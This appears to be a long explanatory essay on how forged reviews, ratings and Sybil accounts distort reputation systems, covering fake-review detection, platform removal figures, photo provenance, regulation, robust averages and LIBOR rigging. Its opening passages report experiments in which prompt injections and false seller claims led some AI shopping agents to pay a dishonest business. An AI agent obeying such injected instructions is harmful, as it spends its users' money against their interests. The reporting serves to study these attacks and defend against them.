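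Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, but a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injections often made them send every payment to the dishonest business, and false claims without hidden instructions also increased its sales. Fake awards and invented praise worked especially well on the two smaller models. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

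Bansal and colleagues also found that an agent can ignore false claims and still choose badly. In a separate test, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it between 60 and 100 percent of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted false claims, always took the first offer in some settings. This suggests that a dishonest seller could sell more by answering quickly than by lying well, and that a seller with many accounts might have a better chance of being first.

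Longer lists of businesses also led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Sonnet 4. A seller with many accounts could lengthen the list with copies of itself, although the experiment did not test this.

### One car dealer with nine names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested a seller with many accounts. In its simulation, 12 AI buyers and 12 AI sellers traded used cars for 50 rounds. One dishonest seller controlled three, six or nine of the 12 seller accounts. Each of its cars was worth $5,000, but it described them as better than they were and wrote each account's listings in a different style. A buyer who paid $45,000 for a supposedly mint car would lose $40,000.

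Buyers voted on a seller after each purchase, and the seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among the last ten. Whenever the reputation of one of the dishonest seller's accounts fell below 0.3, the seller replaced that account with a new one that started at 0.8. The higher reputation made it worthwhile to start again. A lower starting reputation would reduce this incentive but make it harder for honest newcomers to attract buyers.

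Three dishonest accounts took less than 5 percent of sellers' revenue, and nine took between 10 and 17 percent. Gemini 3 Flash was fooled less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. Buyers did quite well considering that nine dishonest accounts made up three-quarters of the sellers, though Karten and colleagues treat the result as a failure. The fraud also did damage beyond the revenue it took, because buyers became more cautious and made about six bids per round instead of ten. Part of this drop may reflect that only three honest sellers were left.

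When Gemini faced six dishonest accounts, telling buyers to compare each price with the usual range and watch for false descriptions reduced the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30 percent. Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for detecting fraudulent sellers, buying good cars and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose from 88 to 92 percent, while the number of dishonest accounts in training increased from three to about seven.

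This is only weak evidence that training helps. The rate varied between 87 and 95 percent during training, so a gain of four points could depend on when the researchers measured it. The trained model still bought from honest sellers, which matters because a buyer could avoid every fraud by buying nothing. The dishonest seller didn't learn from its failures, but a real one could rewrite its listings until they worked.

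### Adding up a whole market

People may also judge an agent market as a whole by its total number of transactions or its average satisfaction. Forgeries can distort these figures even if the forger only wanted to promote one agent. On the three blockchains, removing the flagged feedback reduces the total from about 155,000 records to 12,000. The smaller figure probably undercounts independent feedback if the method wrongly flagged some customers, but the gap shows how little the larger one can be trusted.

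Total transactions are also easy to inflate, because someone who controls two wallets can send the same money back and forth and lose only the fees. The total is uncertain even without fraud. Many agents pay through a system called x402, but Xiong and colleagues could not distinguish its payments from other transfers of the same type, so their count of x402 payments is an upper limit. Deals that leave no trace on the blockchain are not counted. A comment on the forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* therefore distinguishes reputation on the blockchain, which it calls "a projection of trust activity", from trust itself.

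Errors tend to cancel out in an average over a whole market if they are independent, but forged ratings are not, since one forger may post thousands with the same score. An average of all the ratings on BNB Smart Chain would mostly reflect the 20 reviewers with a common funder. If each rated agent counted equally instead, those reviewers' weight in the average would fall from about 74 percent to at most 7 percent, because they rated only 312 of 4,310 agents. A forger could respond by registering and rating more agents.

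ERC-8004 uses a plain average, so a single record can distort the figure for a whole market. If the average on Base were 60, one rating of about −7.4 million would reduce it to zero. Honest records can also distort it, because users enter different kinds of numbers in the same field. On Base, 732 records give an agent's revenue in dollars, averaging about $1,640. They make up only 0.6 percent of the records but would raise the average "rating" by more than nine points. All of these revenue figures could be true, so the error lies in how the metric is defined.

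Replacing accounts also inflates average reputation. In the car market, each time the dishonest seller swaps an account just below 0.3 for a new one at 0.8, the average across the 12 sellers rises by about 0.04, even though the same seller is offering the same cars. This is a form of filtering, because the old account's bad votes drop out of the average. Average satisfaction would also leave out buyers who became too suspicious to buy anything.

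It is often unclear who would correct such figures. A single honest seller gains little from making a market-wide average more accurate, and the market's investors may benefit from large totals.

Karten and colleagues propose the Economic Alignment Score, a market-wide measure that averages four parts: price stability and the avoidance of bankruptcies, resistance to fraud, the survival of firms, and profit. Their trained model scored 0.79, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT 5.4. However, they trained it in the simulated markets used for the test, and they scale each part relative to the best model tested, so adding a model can change every model's score.

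The fraud part combines the share of dishonest accounts that buyers detect with the share of purchases that are deceptive. Karten and colleagues can calculate both because they chose which sellers would be dishonest and know what every car is worth. The operator of a real market would have to estimate them from listings and votes that the forger can also manipulate.

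## Can platforms recognise forged inputs or keep them out?

A platform can defend a metric before computing it by searching the records it has received for forgeries, or by asking for provenance, meaning checkable evidence of who or what produced a record and how. Governments can also punish forgers, which makes forgery riskier even where a platform does little.

### When most of the flags are wrong

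Suppose a platform runs a detection program on 10,000 reviews, and the program correctly classifies 93 percent of the fake reviews and 93 percent of the honest ones.

| Share of reviews that are fake | Fakes flagged | Fakes missed | Honest reviews flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 930 | 70 | 630 | 60% |
| 2% | 186 | 14 | 686 | 21% |

The program is equally good in both rows, but when fakes are rare, there are so many honest reviews that the ones it wrongly flags outnumber the fakes it finds. In general, if a share π of reviews is fake, and the program flags a share s of the fakes and a share e of the honest reviews, the share of flags that are correct is πs / (πs + (1 − π)e). For 95 percent of flags to be correct when 2 percent of reviews are fake, the program could wrongly flag only about one honest review in 1,000.

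These mistakes can distort a rating as well as annoy customers. If the program tends to flag honest, enthusiastic reviews as fraud, a platform that deletes them is itself filtering out true records, and it will lower the ratings of honest shops. The shop with 100 honest reviews would drop from 3.50 to 3.40 if it lost six of its 40 five-star reviews.

The largest sites can hardly check every flag by hand. Google Maps users shared over a billion reviews in 2025 (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). If 2 percent were fake, the program in the table would flag nearly 69 million genuine reviews.

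### Words, photos and shared reviewers

To find out which signals work, researchers need to know which products bought reviews. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, used the roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook, and 2,714 competing products. They trained classifiers on four-fifths of the products and tested them on the rest. They classified products rather than individual reviews.

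One classifier used only the words in a product's reviews. Another used metadata, such as the timing of reviews, their star ratings and how many readers found them helpful. A third compared photos. The fourth used a network in which two products are linked if the same person has reviewed both.

The most useful network feature was the clustering coefficient, which measures how often the products that share reviewers with a given product also share reviewers with one another. A lamp with genuine reviews might share one reviewer with a tent and another with a cookbook, but the tent and the cookbook probably have no reviewer in common. A lamp whose seller recruits reviewers on Facebook shares them with a headset and a juicer whose sellers use the same small pool of people, so the headset and the juicer probably share reviewers too.

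The last column of the table applies the error rates to a market in which 10 percent of products buy reviews.

| Evidence used | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 34% | 21% | 15% |
| Text | 56% | 7% | 47% |
| Metadata | 75% | 14% | 37% |
| Network | 80% | 16% | 35% |
| Everything | 83% | 12% | 44% |

The text classifier clears 93 percent of the other products but misses 44 percent of the review buyers. It gives fewer false alarms than the network classifier partly because its cut-off happens to be stricter. The network classifier has only a small advantage on a fairer measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. It scores a random review buyer above a random other product 89 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the text classifier.

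Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because the researchers could have missed competitors who bought reviews. The network's success may also depend on where the researchers looked, since all the known buyers recruited in Facebook groups and so shared a pool of reviewers. Sellers who recruit privately might not cluster the same way.

A platform may be able to find clusters of products with bought reviews without knowing in advance which sellers buy them. Sherry He and colleagues sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups by their metadata and network features. Two groups, with 3.4 percent of the products, contained about 70 percent of those that the full classifier flagged as having bought reviews. However, the classifier was trained on the same kinds of features, so some of this agreement is to be expected.

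### What can a forger change cheaply?

The small advantage of network evidence should grow once forgers know how a platform detects them, because they can change the text of a review with almost no effort. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, the economist Brett Hollenbeck says that text-based methods often work poorly because the writers are paid to get past Amazon's filter. AI has made rewriting even easier, and people can't recognise a carefully made AI review.

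Textual clues to fake reviews may also result from how researchers obtained the fakes. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) discusses a 2011 study by Ott and colleagues, who hired people online to write fake hotel reviews. The genuine reviews were more specific about the hotels' layout, but the hired writers had never visited the hotels. A hotel employee writing a fake review would know the layout.

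Forgers can also adjust the metadata by spreading reviews over several weeks, adding photos, or asking for an occasional four-star rating. Amazon sellers already tell recruits to wait ten days before posting. Finding new reviewers for each product is harder. Shared reviewers create suspicious links between products, so a broker who supplies 50 reviews to one seller needs 50 people who have not worked for its other clients, and another 50 for the next seller. New accounts would avoid these links, but platforms already treat new reviewers with caution. Sellers of GitHub stars face much the same choice between throwaway accounts and reused ones.

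Outsiders can also see much of this network. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) describes a method that found 92.2 percent of a set of known recruits using only public data. Of the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked most suspicious, 87 were for products that had appeared in Facebook recruitment groups. In the large 2023 Amazon review corpus, the method found about one in eight verified-purchase five-star reviews in structures that look like coordinated recruitment.

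An honest customer can review a product that also has recruited reviewers, so this doesn't mean that one in eight was fake. The 87 percent applies to the most suspicious bursts, and accuracy is probably lower for those further down the list. But the method could let a regulator or journalist check a platform's claims without its private data, which matters because a platform can lose revenue by quietly removing fakes.

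If a platform bans sellers of suspect products, a seller can get a rival banned by buying obvious fake reviews for the rival's product. Buying 20 five-star reviews for a $24 product would cost about $520. He and colleagues therefore suggest lowering suspect products in the search results instead, enough to cancel the gain from the fake reviews. Rivals could still exploit this penalty, but an honest seller would stay in business.

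### What Trustpilot's removals count

Platforms often report how many fakes they have removed. Trustpilot (2026) said it removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11 percent of the 70 million submitted, up from 4.5 million, or 7 percent, in 2024. Software made 91 percent of the removals, and a team of over 200 specialists made the rest.

The company attributes the rise to growth and better detection. Growth can explain more removals but not a higher percentage. Better detection could explain the higher percentage, but so could more forging or more false alarms.

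The 2025 total is compatible with very different amounts of fraud, as three invented cases show.

| If Trustpilot's system… | Fakes submitted | Honest reviews removed | Fakes left on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| catches every fake and never errs | 7.8 million | 0 | 0 |
| catches half the fakes and makes no false alarms | 15.6 million | 0 | 7.8 million |
| is right about 93% of fakes and 93% of honest reviews | 3.4 million | 4.7 million | 0.2 million |

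In the second case, one in eight of the remaining reviews is fake. In the third, more than half of the reviews the company removed were honest. Trustpilot says it doesn't "always catch everything", but readers can't work out how much it misses from the number of removals.

The company also changed the denominator from active reviews in its previous report to submitted reviews in the new one. If "active" means reviews that remained after removals, the old method would put the 2025 figure at about 12.5 percent. SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* gave 7.4 percent for 2024, slightly above the 7 percent in the new release. On that reading of "active", the change makes the rise look slightly smaller, so it can't explain the rise. It does make comparisons with earlier years less exact, including with the 5.7 percent that DIGIT reported for 2020, which covered "harmful" reviews as well as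 fake ones.

Planting fakes gives better evidence of what gets through. Walsh's *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes how the consumer organisation Which? invented a company, Gold Lion Labs, and bought reviews for it from a broker. This was some years ago, when Britain's current law on fake reviews was only a plan. Within three weeks, the company had 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot and a score of 4.6, against a category average of 3.6. Two reviewers had posted the same text in French, which said the company and its reviews were fake.

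The company gained 19 Google reviews within a week and 11 Facebook reviews in one day. Together, 19 of the Facebook profiles had reviewed 168 other businesses, the kind of overlap used in network detection. Facebook at first removed only 18 of the 29 profiles that Which? reported, and took more than a month to remove the rest.

The investigation shows that fakes got through, but not what share did, because Which? doesn't report how many the broker tried to post. An auditor could estimate the share by planting a known number of fake reviews and counting how many survive. If 30 of 100 planted reviews survived for a month, and all 7.8 million reviews the platform removed were fake, then about 11.1 million fakes had arrived and 3.3 million remained. The estimate would be reliable only to the extent that the planted fakes resembled those that forgers actually use.

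### A booking before a review

A site can require proof of purchase instead of searching for fakes. Mayzlin and colleagues compared the travel sites TripAdvisor and Expedia. At the time, TripAdvisor let anyone with an email address review a hotel, while Expedia required reviewers to have booked at least one night at that hotel through its site in the previous six months.

Using data on 2,931 American hotels, they tested whether ratings on the two sites differed most for hotels whose owners, or whose neighbours' owners, had most to gain from forging. They did not try to identify individual fakes. They expected small owners to forge more, because a large company that gets caught at one hotel damages the reputation of its others.

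Hotels with an independent hotel within half a kilometre had a larger share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. The gap between the sites was 4.7 percentage points wider for these hotels than for isolated ones, or about six extra bad reviews for the average hotel, which had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. An independent hotel with a small owner also had about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel whose owner had several properties.

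The evidence that hotels posted fake bad reviews of their neighbours is stronger than the evidence that they posted fake good reviews of themselves. TripAdvisor's users may have liked independent hotels more than Expedia's users did, but they had no obvious reason to dislike the hotels next to an independent one. The estimated effect of a hotel's own characteristics also fell by about half when Mayzlin and colleagues controlled for things like its age and price class. Because these results compare kinds of hotel, they don't show how many of TripAdvisor's reviews were fake in total.

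Unlike the attackers on TripAdvisor, Amazon sellers mostly promote themselves. To attack a rival on Amazon, a seller has to buy the rival's product, whereas attackers on TripAdvisor paid nothing. A hotel also has few close competitors, so a neighbour that attacks it will gain more of the guests it loses.

Expedia's policy reduced forging but also led to far fewer reviews, which makes an average less reliable. Suppose honest opinions of a hotel are distributed like those of the shop with 100 reviews. An open site has 113 honest reviews and seven forged fives, and a booking-only site has 30 honest reviews and no fakes. The open site's average will typically miss the true mean by about 0.16 stars and the booking-only site's by 0.29, so the open site is more accurate despite the fakes. The booking-only site would need about 91 reviews to be as accurate. If 30 of the open site's 120 reviews were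 forged fives, its typical error would be 0.40 stars, and the booking-only site could match that with 16 reviews.

### What "verified" means

A purchase check shows only that a transaction took place, so Amazon reviewers who are refunded for their purchases still pass it. In *Leveraging Public Traces*, nearly one in five of all five-star Amazon reviews fell inside the suspicious structures, compared with one in eight of those from verified purchases. The check seems to help, but many suspicious reviews still pass it.

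Real buyers can also leave ratings that don't reflect experience with what they bought. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Charges Review Platform Sitejabber With Deceiving Consumers*, the review platform Sitejabber asked buyers for ratings at the point of sale, before they had experienced the product or service. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that Sitejabber used these responses to inflate its clients' ratings and review counts.

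Verification doesn't stop a business from choosing who gets to post, either. The Italian Competition Authority found that Trustpilot's paid services let businesses select which customers to invite, so ratings could be unrepresentative even if every review was true (*Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice*, 2026). It also faulted the company for inadequate checks, even on reviews that Trustpilot labelled as verified. Trustpilot told Reuters that it strongly disagreed and would appeal.

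### A genuine photo of a false scene

Photos can support a review, and C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, can show where a photo came from. The coalition's members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera that follows the standard computes a hash of the photo file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The camera signs the hash and details such as the time and device with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature against the signer's certificate.

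A valid signature shows which device or program signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was what it seemed. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *The Scam After The Scam* (2026) describes an FTC complaint against Digital Forensics, an Ohio firm that promised to help victims of sexual blackmail. According to the complaint, the firm paid rideshare drivers to collect its paperwork and photograph it in front of an empty office building. The drivers then posted the photos with glowing Google reviews, as if they had just left a meeting. Signed photos would have made these reviews more convincing, because the time, place and camera were all real.

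C2PA is spreading unevenly. Google's Pixel 10 phones, launched in 2025, sign every picture taken with the built-in camera app. Many websites still strip the signature when they compress an upload, and most genuine photos never had one, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery. The signing device can also fail. In 2025, photographers discovered that a Nikon camera would sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

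### One person, one account

Proof of personhood is a defence against Sybil identities. It aims to show that each account belongs to a different person, ideally without revealing who that person is. The best-known scheme is World, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Its device scans a person's irises, turns the pattern into a code and compares it with earlier codes to stop the same person registering twice. World said in 2025 that it had verified more than ten million people.

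A proof-of-personhood check would have stopped Michael Smith from opening thousands of streaming accounts under invented names, but not the Singapore supplier, who recruited real people. If each person could review a shop only once, the 72 forged five-star ratings in the earlier example would need 72 people and, at the advertised rate of S$1 to S$2 per review, would cost S$72 to S$144. Proof of personhood therefore matters most for counts that take thousands of accounts to inflate and least for small shops, where a few dozen reviews can change the rating.

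People can also sell an account after passing the check, or let a program run it. News reports described a black market in World accounts as early as 2023. Privacy is another obstacle, and in 2024 Spain's data-protection agency ordered the company behind World to stop collecting scans there.

Proof of personhood also depends on a central authority to vouch for identities, and Douceur proved in 2002 that such an authority is hard to avoid in a large network. He showed that if newcomers are instead admitted when a set number of existing members vouch for them, that many cheats working together can admit as many false identities as they like. World avoids this problem by acting as the central authority itself, so everyone who relies on its check has to trust its devices and the people who operate them.

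### What the US rule punishes

People whose forged inputs pass a technical check can still face legal action. The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and payment that depends on whether a review is positive or negative (Revision Legal's *FTC Clamps Down on False and Misleading Customer Reviews*). It also covers undisclosed reviews by insiders, some ways of suppressing criticism, and the misuse of follower and view counts (JD Supra's *FTC Warns Businesses to Comply with the Agency’s Consumer Review Rule*).

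The FTC could already sue over deceptive reviews under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The rule adds civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. A seller who made $20 from each fake review would lose money on average if the chance of paying the full penalty for each one exceeded about 1 in 2,650. The total penalty also grows with the number of fakes, unlike the fixed fine in the earlier example. The penalty is large enough that its effect depends on how often the FTC catches violators.

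Enforcement began slowly. On 22 December 2025, the FTC warned ten unnamed companies that they might be breaking the rule. The letters said that staff had "reason to believe" there were violations, but this was not a formal finding, according to Crowell & Moring. By then, the agency had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave (DLA Piper, 2025). That case mainly concerned false earnings claims, and the testimonials at issue came from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company.

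The FTC also retreated from pursuing toolmakers. In 2024, it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating reviews for its users. Mondaq reports that the FTC later concluded that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

In May 2026, the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home-repair business that employed no technicians. It had allegedly created over 15,000 fake business profiles on Google (Department of Justice) and invented five-star reviews to dilute the one-star reviews of real customers (FTC). The complaint includes claims under the Consumer Reviews Rule and seeks civil penalties, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

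Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) compares two October 2026 complaints that show the limits of the rule.

GovAssist allegedly posed as a government passport service and told visitors to its website that real customers had praised it on a review platform. The FTC says many of those reviews were fabricated, but doesn't say in its complaint who wrote or bought them. The rule's ban on fake reviews applies only to those who write, create, buy or sell them. The FTC therefore charged GovAssist under Section 5, for claiming the reviews were genuine.

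In the Digital Forensics case, the FTC had evidence about who was responsible. It alleges that employees posted fake reviews and that the firm paid outsiders, including the rideshare drivers, to post more. Of the three counts about fake praise, two rely on the rule, one for creating fake reviews and one for buying them, and the third relies on Section 5.

The complaint also alleges that the firm hid criticism by sending unhappy customers to fake websites of the Better Business Bureau, an organisation that handles complaints about companies, where their reviews would never appear. It further alleges that the firm offered refunds only to customers who signed agreements not to criticise it. The FTC charged the firm over the spoofing but not over this filtering, which the complaint also calls unlawful. Legal 500 says that the rule doesn't cover the filtering, although the FTC could have used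 Section 5 or a separate law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act.

### Making the platform responsible

The US rule exempts businesses that merely host reviews from some of its bans, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Announces Final Order Against AI-Enabled Review Platform Sitejabber*. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act gives hosts more responsibility. It has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

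In 2012, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority told TripAdvisor to stop claiming that its reviews were honest and came from real travellers, because the site couldn't be sure this was true. In January 2025, Google promised Britain's competition authority that it would put warnings on the listings of British businesses that had boosted their ratings with fake reviews. Amazon made its own commitments that June, including penalties for sellers. These measures will only work if the companies can find the fake reviews.

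### Do penalties deter forgers?

There is little direct evidence that the new laws have reduced forging. Trustpilot's removal rate rose in 2025, the first full year of the US rule, but that could reflect more fraud or better detection. The first cases also suggest that some firms are hard to deter. FTC lawyers told the court that Digital Forensics had carried on "despite many complaints and multiple inquiries from consumer protection agencies", according to Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted*. The firm is contesting the case. It stopped only when a judge granted a temporary order, which FTC (2026) announced in October.

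Pressure can make a broker stop selling reviews for a particular platform. After the Which? investigation, Trustpilot sent the broker a cease-and-desist letter, and the broker withdrew its Trustpilot service. Walsh doesn't report that the broker stopped selling Google or Facebook reviews, so its customers may have switched to buying those.

Researchers could test whether the laws deter forgers by comparing unverified reviews with verified ones before and after each law took effect, as Lerman and colleagues did for AI releases. If they do, the gap between the two kinds of review should narrow, and it should narrow more in the countries the laws cover than elsewhere.

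The best evidence for deterrence so far comes from the hotels, and it concerns reputation rather than fines. Hotels had a higher share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, but the difference was 3.1 percentage points smaller for hotels whose owners had several properties. This fits the idea that owners with more to lose forge less, although the two sites' users may also have had different tastes. A firm like Premium Home Service, which allegedly traded under scores of invented names, can abandon any name that gets a bad reputation.

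## Can a better way of combining records make forgeries harmless?

Some forgeries get past every check, so a platform may also want a formula that limits their damage. Robust aggregation combines records so that a limited share of false ones can change the result only slightly.

### How many false records does it take?

A formula's breakdown point is the smallest share of false records that can push its result arbitrarily far. The mean's breakdown point is practically zero, because one extreme record is enough. On ERC-8004, for example, a single rating could wipe out the score of the most-rated agent.

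The median is the middle record when the records are sorted, and its breakdown point is one half. A forger would need about 1,552 false ratings to move the median of that agent's 1,552 ratings just as far. At the fee on Base, those would cost about $4 instead of a quarter of a cent.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the records at each end and averages the rest. The 20% trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest fifths, so its breakdown point is about 20%. Choosing how much to trim requires some idea of how common forgery is. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes a version by Lugosi and Mendelson that takes the corrupted share as an input and works only if that share is below one half.

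### Why some error always remains

Suppose a shop's page shows 121 reviews: 20 with one star, 10 with two, 10 with three, 20 with four and 61 with five. These could be 121 honest reviews with a mean of 3.76, or the 100 honest reviews from the earlier example, with a mean of 3.50, plus 21 forged fives. Any formula that uses only the star ratings gives the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them it must miss the honest mean by at least 0.13 stars. More reviews don't help if the forged share stays the same, because 12,100 reviews in these proportions would give the same minimum error.

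*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) uses this kind of argument to prove a general limit. In one case, all honest records are zero. In another, a small share ε of them have the value σ/√ε and the rest are zero. Forgers who can alter a share ε of the records can make the second case look exactly like the first. The two means differ by σ√ε, so any formula must be wrong by at least half of that in one of the cases. If ε is 1 percent, that error is 0.05σ, where σ is roughly the standard deviation of the records in the second case. An average of 400 honest records typically has an error of the same size, so in the worst case a million records with 1 percent forged give an estimate no more accurate than 400 honest ones would.

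According to *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019), the smallest error anyone can guarantee is the sum of ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and error from the corrupted data, which doesn't. A modified trimmed mean comes close to this limit, so a better formula could improve on it only slightly.

### Twenty-one more reviews

These guarantees can mislead when the records are star ratings. In the table, the forger adds 21 reviews to the shop's 100 honest ones.

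| Reviews | Mean | Median | 20% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honest | 3.50 | 4 | 3.83 |
| With 21 forged fives | 3.76 | 5 | 4.21 |
| With 21 forged ones | 3.07 | 3 | 3.11 |

The forged reviews make up 17 percent of the total, which is below the breakdown point of both the median and the trimmed mean. Yet the plain mean moves least, whether the forger praises the shop or attacks it.

Part of the reason is that the scale is short. A breakdown point is the share of forged records needed to move a result arbitrarily far, but no result here can go above five stars or below one. A single extreme record therefore can't drag the mean arbitrarily far, as it could on an unlimited scale, and 21 forged fives can raise it by only 0.26.

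The median still shifts when someone adds records at one end. With 21 extra fives, it moves from between the 50th and 51st records to the 61st. If the records were people's heights, the 50th and the 61st would be almost the same. In the shop's reviews, the 60th is a four and the 61st is a five, so the median rises by a whole star.

The trimmed mean fails because the forgeries look like ordinary records. It drops the 24 highest and 24 lowest of the 121 reviews. The 24 highest are all fives, but 37 fives remain, and the formula can't separate the forged ones from the honest ones. The 24 lowest include all 20 one-star reviews, which are honest. Trimming therefore removes the complaints a dishonest shop would want to hide, and it raises the shop's score from 3.50 to 3.83 even without any forgery.

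Robust formulas work better when honest records lie close together on a wide scale and false ones lie far from them. For example, using the median would almost eliminate the effect of the few ERC-8004 users who entered an agent's revenue in dollars as its rating.

### How banks moved a trimmed mean

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), which determined the interest on mortgages, business loans and trillions of dollars of other contracts, was a trimmed mean. Every working day, 16 large banks each estimated the rate at which they could borrow dollars from other banks just before 11 a.m. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) in which the FSA, Britain's financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million. LIBOR's euro counterpart, EURIBOR, used estimates from at least 40 banks and dropped the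 highest and lowest 15 percent.

Suppose the 16 estimates are 5.01, 5.02 and so on up to 5.16 percent. The middle eight average 5.085. Now the bank with the lowest estimate submits 5.20 instead. The formula drops the 5.20, but 5.05 is now one of the lowest four estimates, so it leaves the average. 5.13 enters, and LIBOR rises to 5.095. Submitting 50 percent would have had the same effect, so the trimming limits how far a single bank can move the rate.

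The limit was too loose for contracts of this size. In March 2006, a Barclays trader wrote that his desk had about $80 billion of contracts tied to the following Monday's three-month dollar rate. He asked for an estimate low enough for Barclays to get "kicked out", meaning that the calculation would drop it. On the Monday, the employee who submitted the rates told another trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting". If both 4.90 and 4.91 were within the middle eight estimates, submitting the lower one reduced LIBOR by an eighth of a basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). A full basis point on $80 billion over three months is worth $2 million, so the reduction was worth $250,000.

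The FSA found at least 173 requests of this kind about dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. It compared 111 of them with what Barclays then submitted. About 70 percent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 percent were not, and the rest were unclear. Some would have matched by chance, but submitters said in several messages that they had changed their figures.

Several banks acting together can move LIBOR further than one bank can. If the four lowest banks in the example all submit 5.20, LIBOR rises by four basis points instead of one. A fifth bank would take the group past the breakdown point, because one of the false estimates would then stay in the average and could move it by any amount. Nobody needed an extreme change, since small ones already paid well. An absurd estimate would also have attracted attention, because each bank's estimates were public.

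At Barclays, the attempts to coordinate with other banks mostly concerned EURIBOR. Before 19 March 2007, one trader planned to build up a position that would gain from a low three-month rate, and he asked traders at other banks to get their estimates lowered. He also tried to influence Barclays' real borrowing that day, since other banks looked at the market when making their estimates. He wrote afterwards that "the trick is you must not do this alone", and the traders involved believed the plan had worked.

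During the financial crisis, banks had another reason to submit falsely low estimates, because a high one suggested that the bank was short of money. On 29 November 2007, a Barclays submitter saw one-month dollars on offer at 5.60 percent and planned to submit 5.50. His managers feared bad publicity, and Barclays submitted 5.30. Barclays believed that other banks' estimates were also too low. Between September 2007 and December 2008, its three-month dollar estimate was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89 percent of the time. If Barclays was right about the others, the trimming often discarded one of the more accurate estimates.

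In *Are interest rate fixings fixed?*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam examined manipulation attempts by up to three banks and found that using a median and enlarging the panel would each substantially reduce a bank's effect. In the example with 16 evenly spaced estimates, the median also moves by one basis point, so its advantage comes from banks' actual estimates clustering in the middle. A median does not help when most of the banks err in the same direction.

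### Replacing estimates with transactions

LIBOR estimates were also hard to prove false. One Barclays submitter admitted to the FSA that he had adjusted his figures by one or two basis points for the traders, but he thought the bank could still have borrowed at the rates he submitted.

Criminal cases against individuals have mostly collapsed, though for a different reason. The Serious Fraud Office won nine convictions over the two rates, and British courts had overturned eight of them by October 2026 (Fakti's *London court overturns trader Christian Bitars conviction* describes the latest). Seven were overturned because of how judges had instructed the juries. The Serious Fraud Office's own *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) stresses that in the first two cases the Supreme Court saw "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted.

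The main replacements for LIBOR kept robust formulas and changed the inputs. The dollar replacement, SOFR, is a median of rates on real overnight loans secured on US government bonds. The sterling replacement, SONIA, drops the top and bottom quarters as LIBOR did, but uses rates on real overnight loans. Both weight each loan by its size. To move either rate, a bank has to find someone to trade with at the wrong price, and the trade leaves a record that a regulator can check.

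The new rates use overnight loans because those are plentiful. Banks almost stopped lending to each other for longer periods in late 2007, so an average of real three-month loans would have had hardly any data.

Transactions can also be forged, since two parties can agree to trade with each other for show. The FSA's *Final Notice* to the Royal Bank of Scotland describes a trader who made two trades with another bank that cancelled each other out, to channel more than £12,000 to a broker. EURIBOR survived in a reformed version. The University of Amsterdam (UvA, 2017) reported that its economists expected the rates to remain vulnerable to collusion even after that year's planned reforms.

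### Raters who earn their influence

A median or an ordinary trimmed mean gives a new account as much influence as an old one. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, instead let raters earn influence by being right. Their algorithm, the influence limiter, works with a system that predicts how much a particular user will like something, such as a film.

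Whenever somebody rates a film, the algorithm records how the rating changes its prediction of another user's rating. If that user later rates the film, the algorithm calculates whether the change made the prediction better or worse. It then limits each rater's influence on the next film, so that he can do no more harm than the good he has done so far plus a small allowance, c/n. A forger with n accounts can therefore do total net damage of at most c, whatever ratings he posts.

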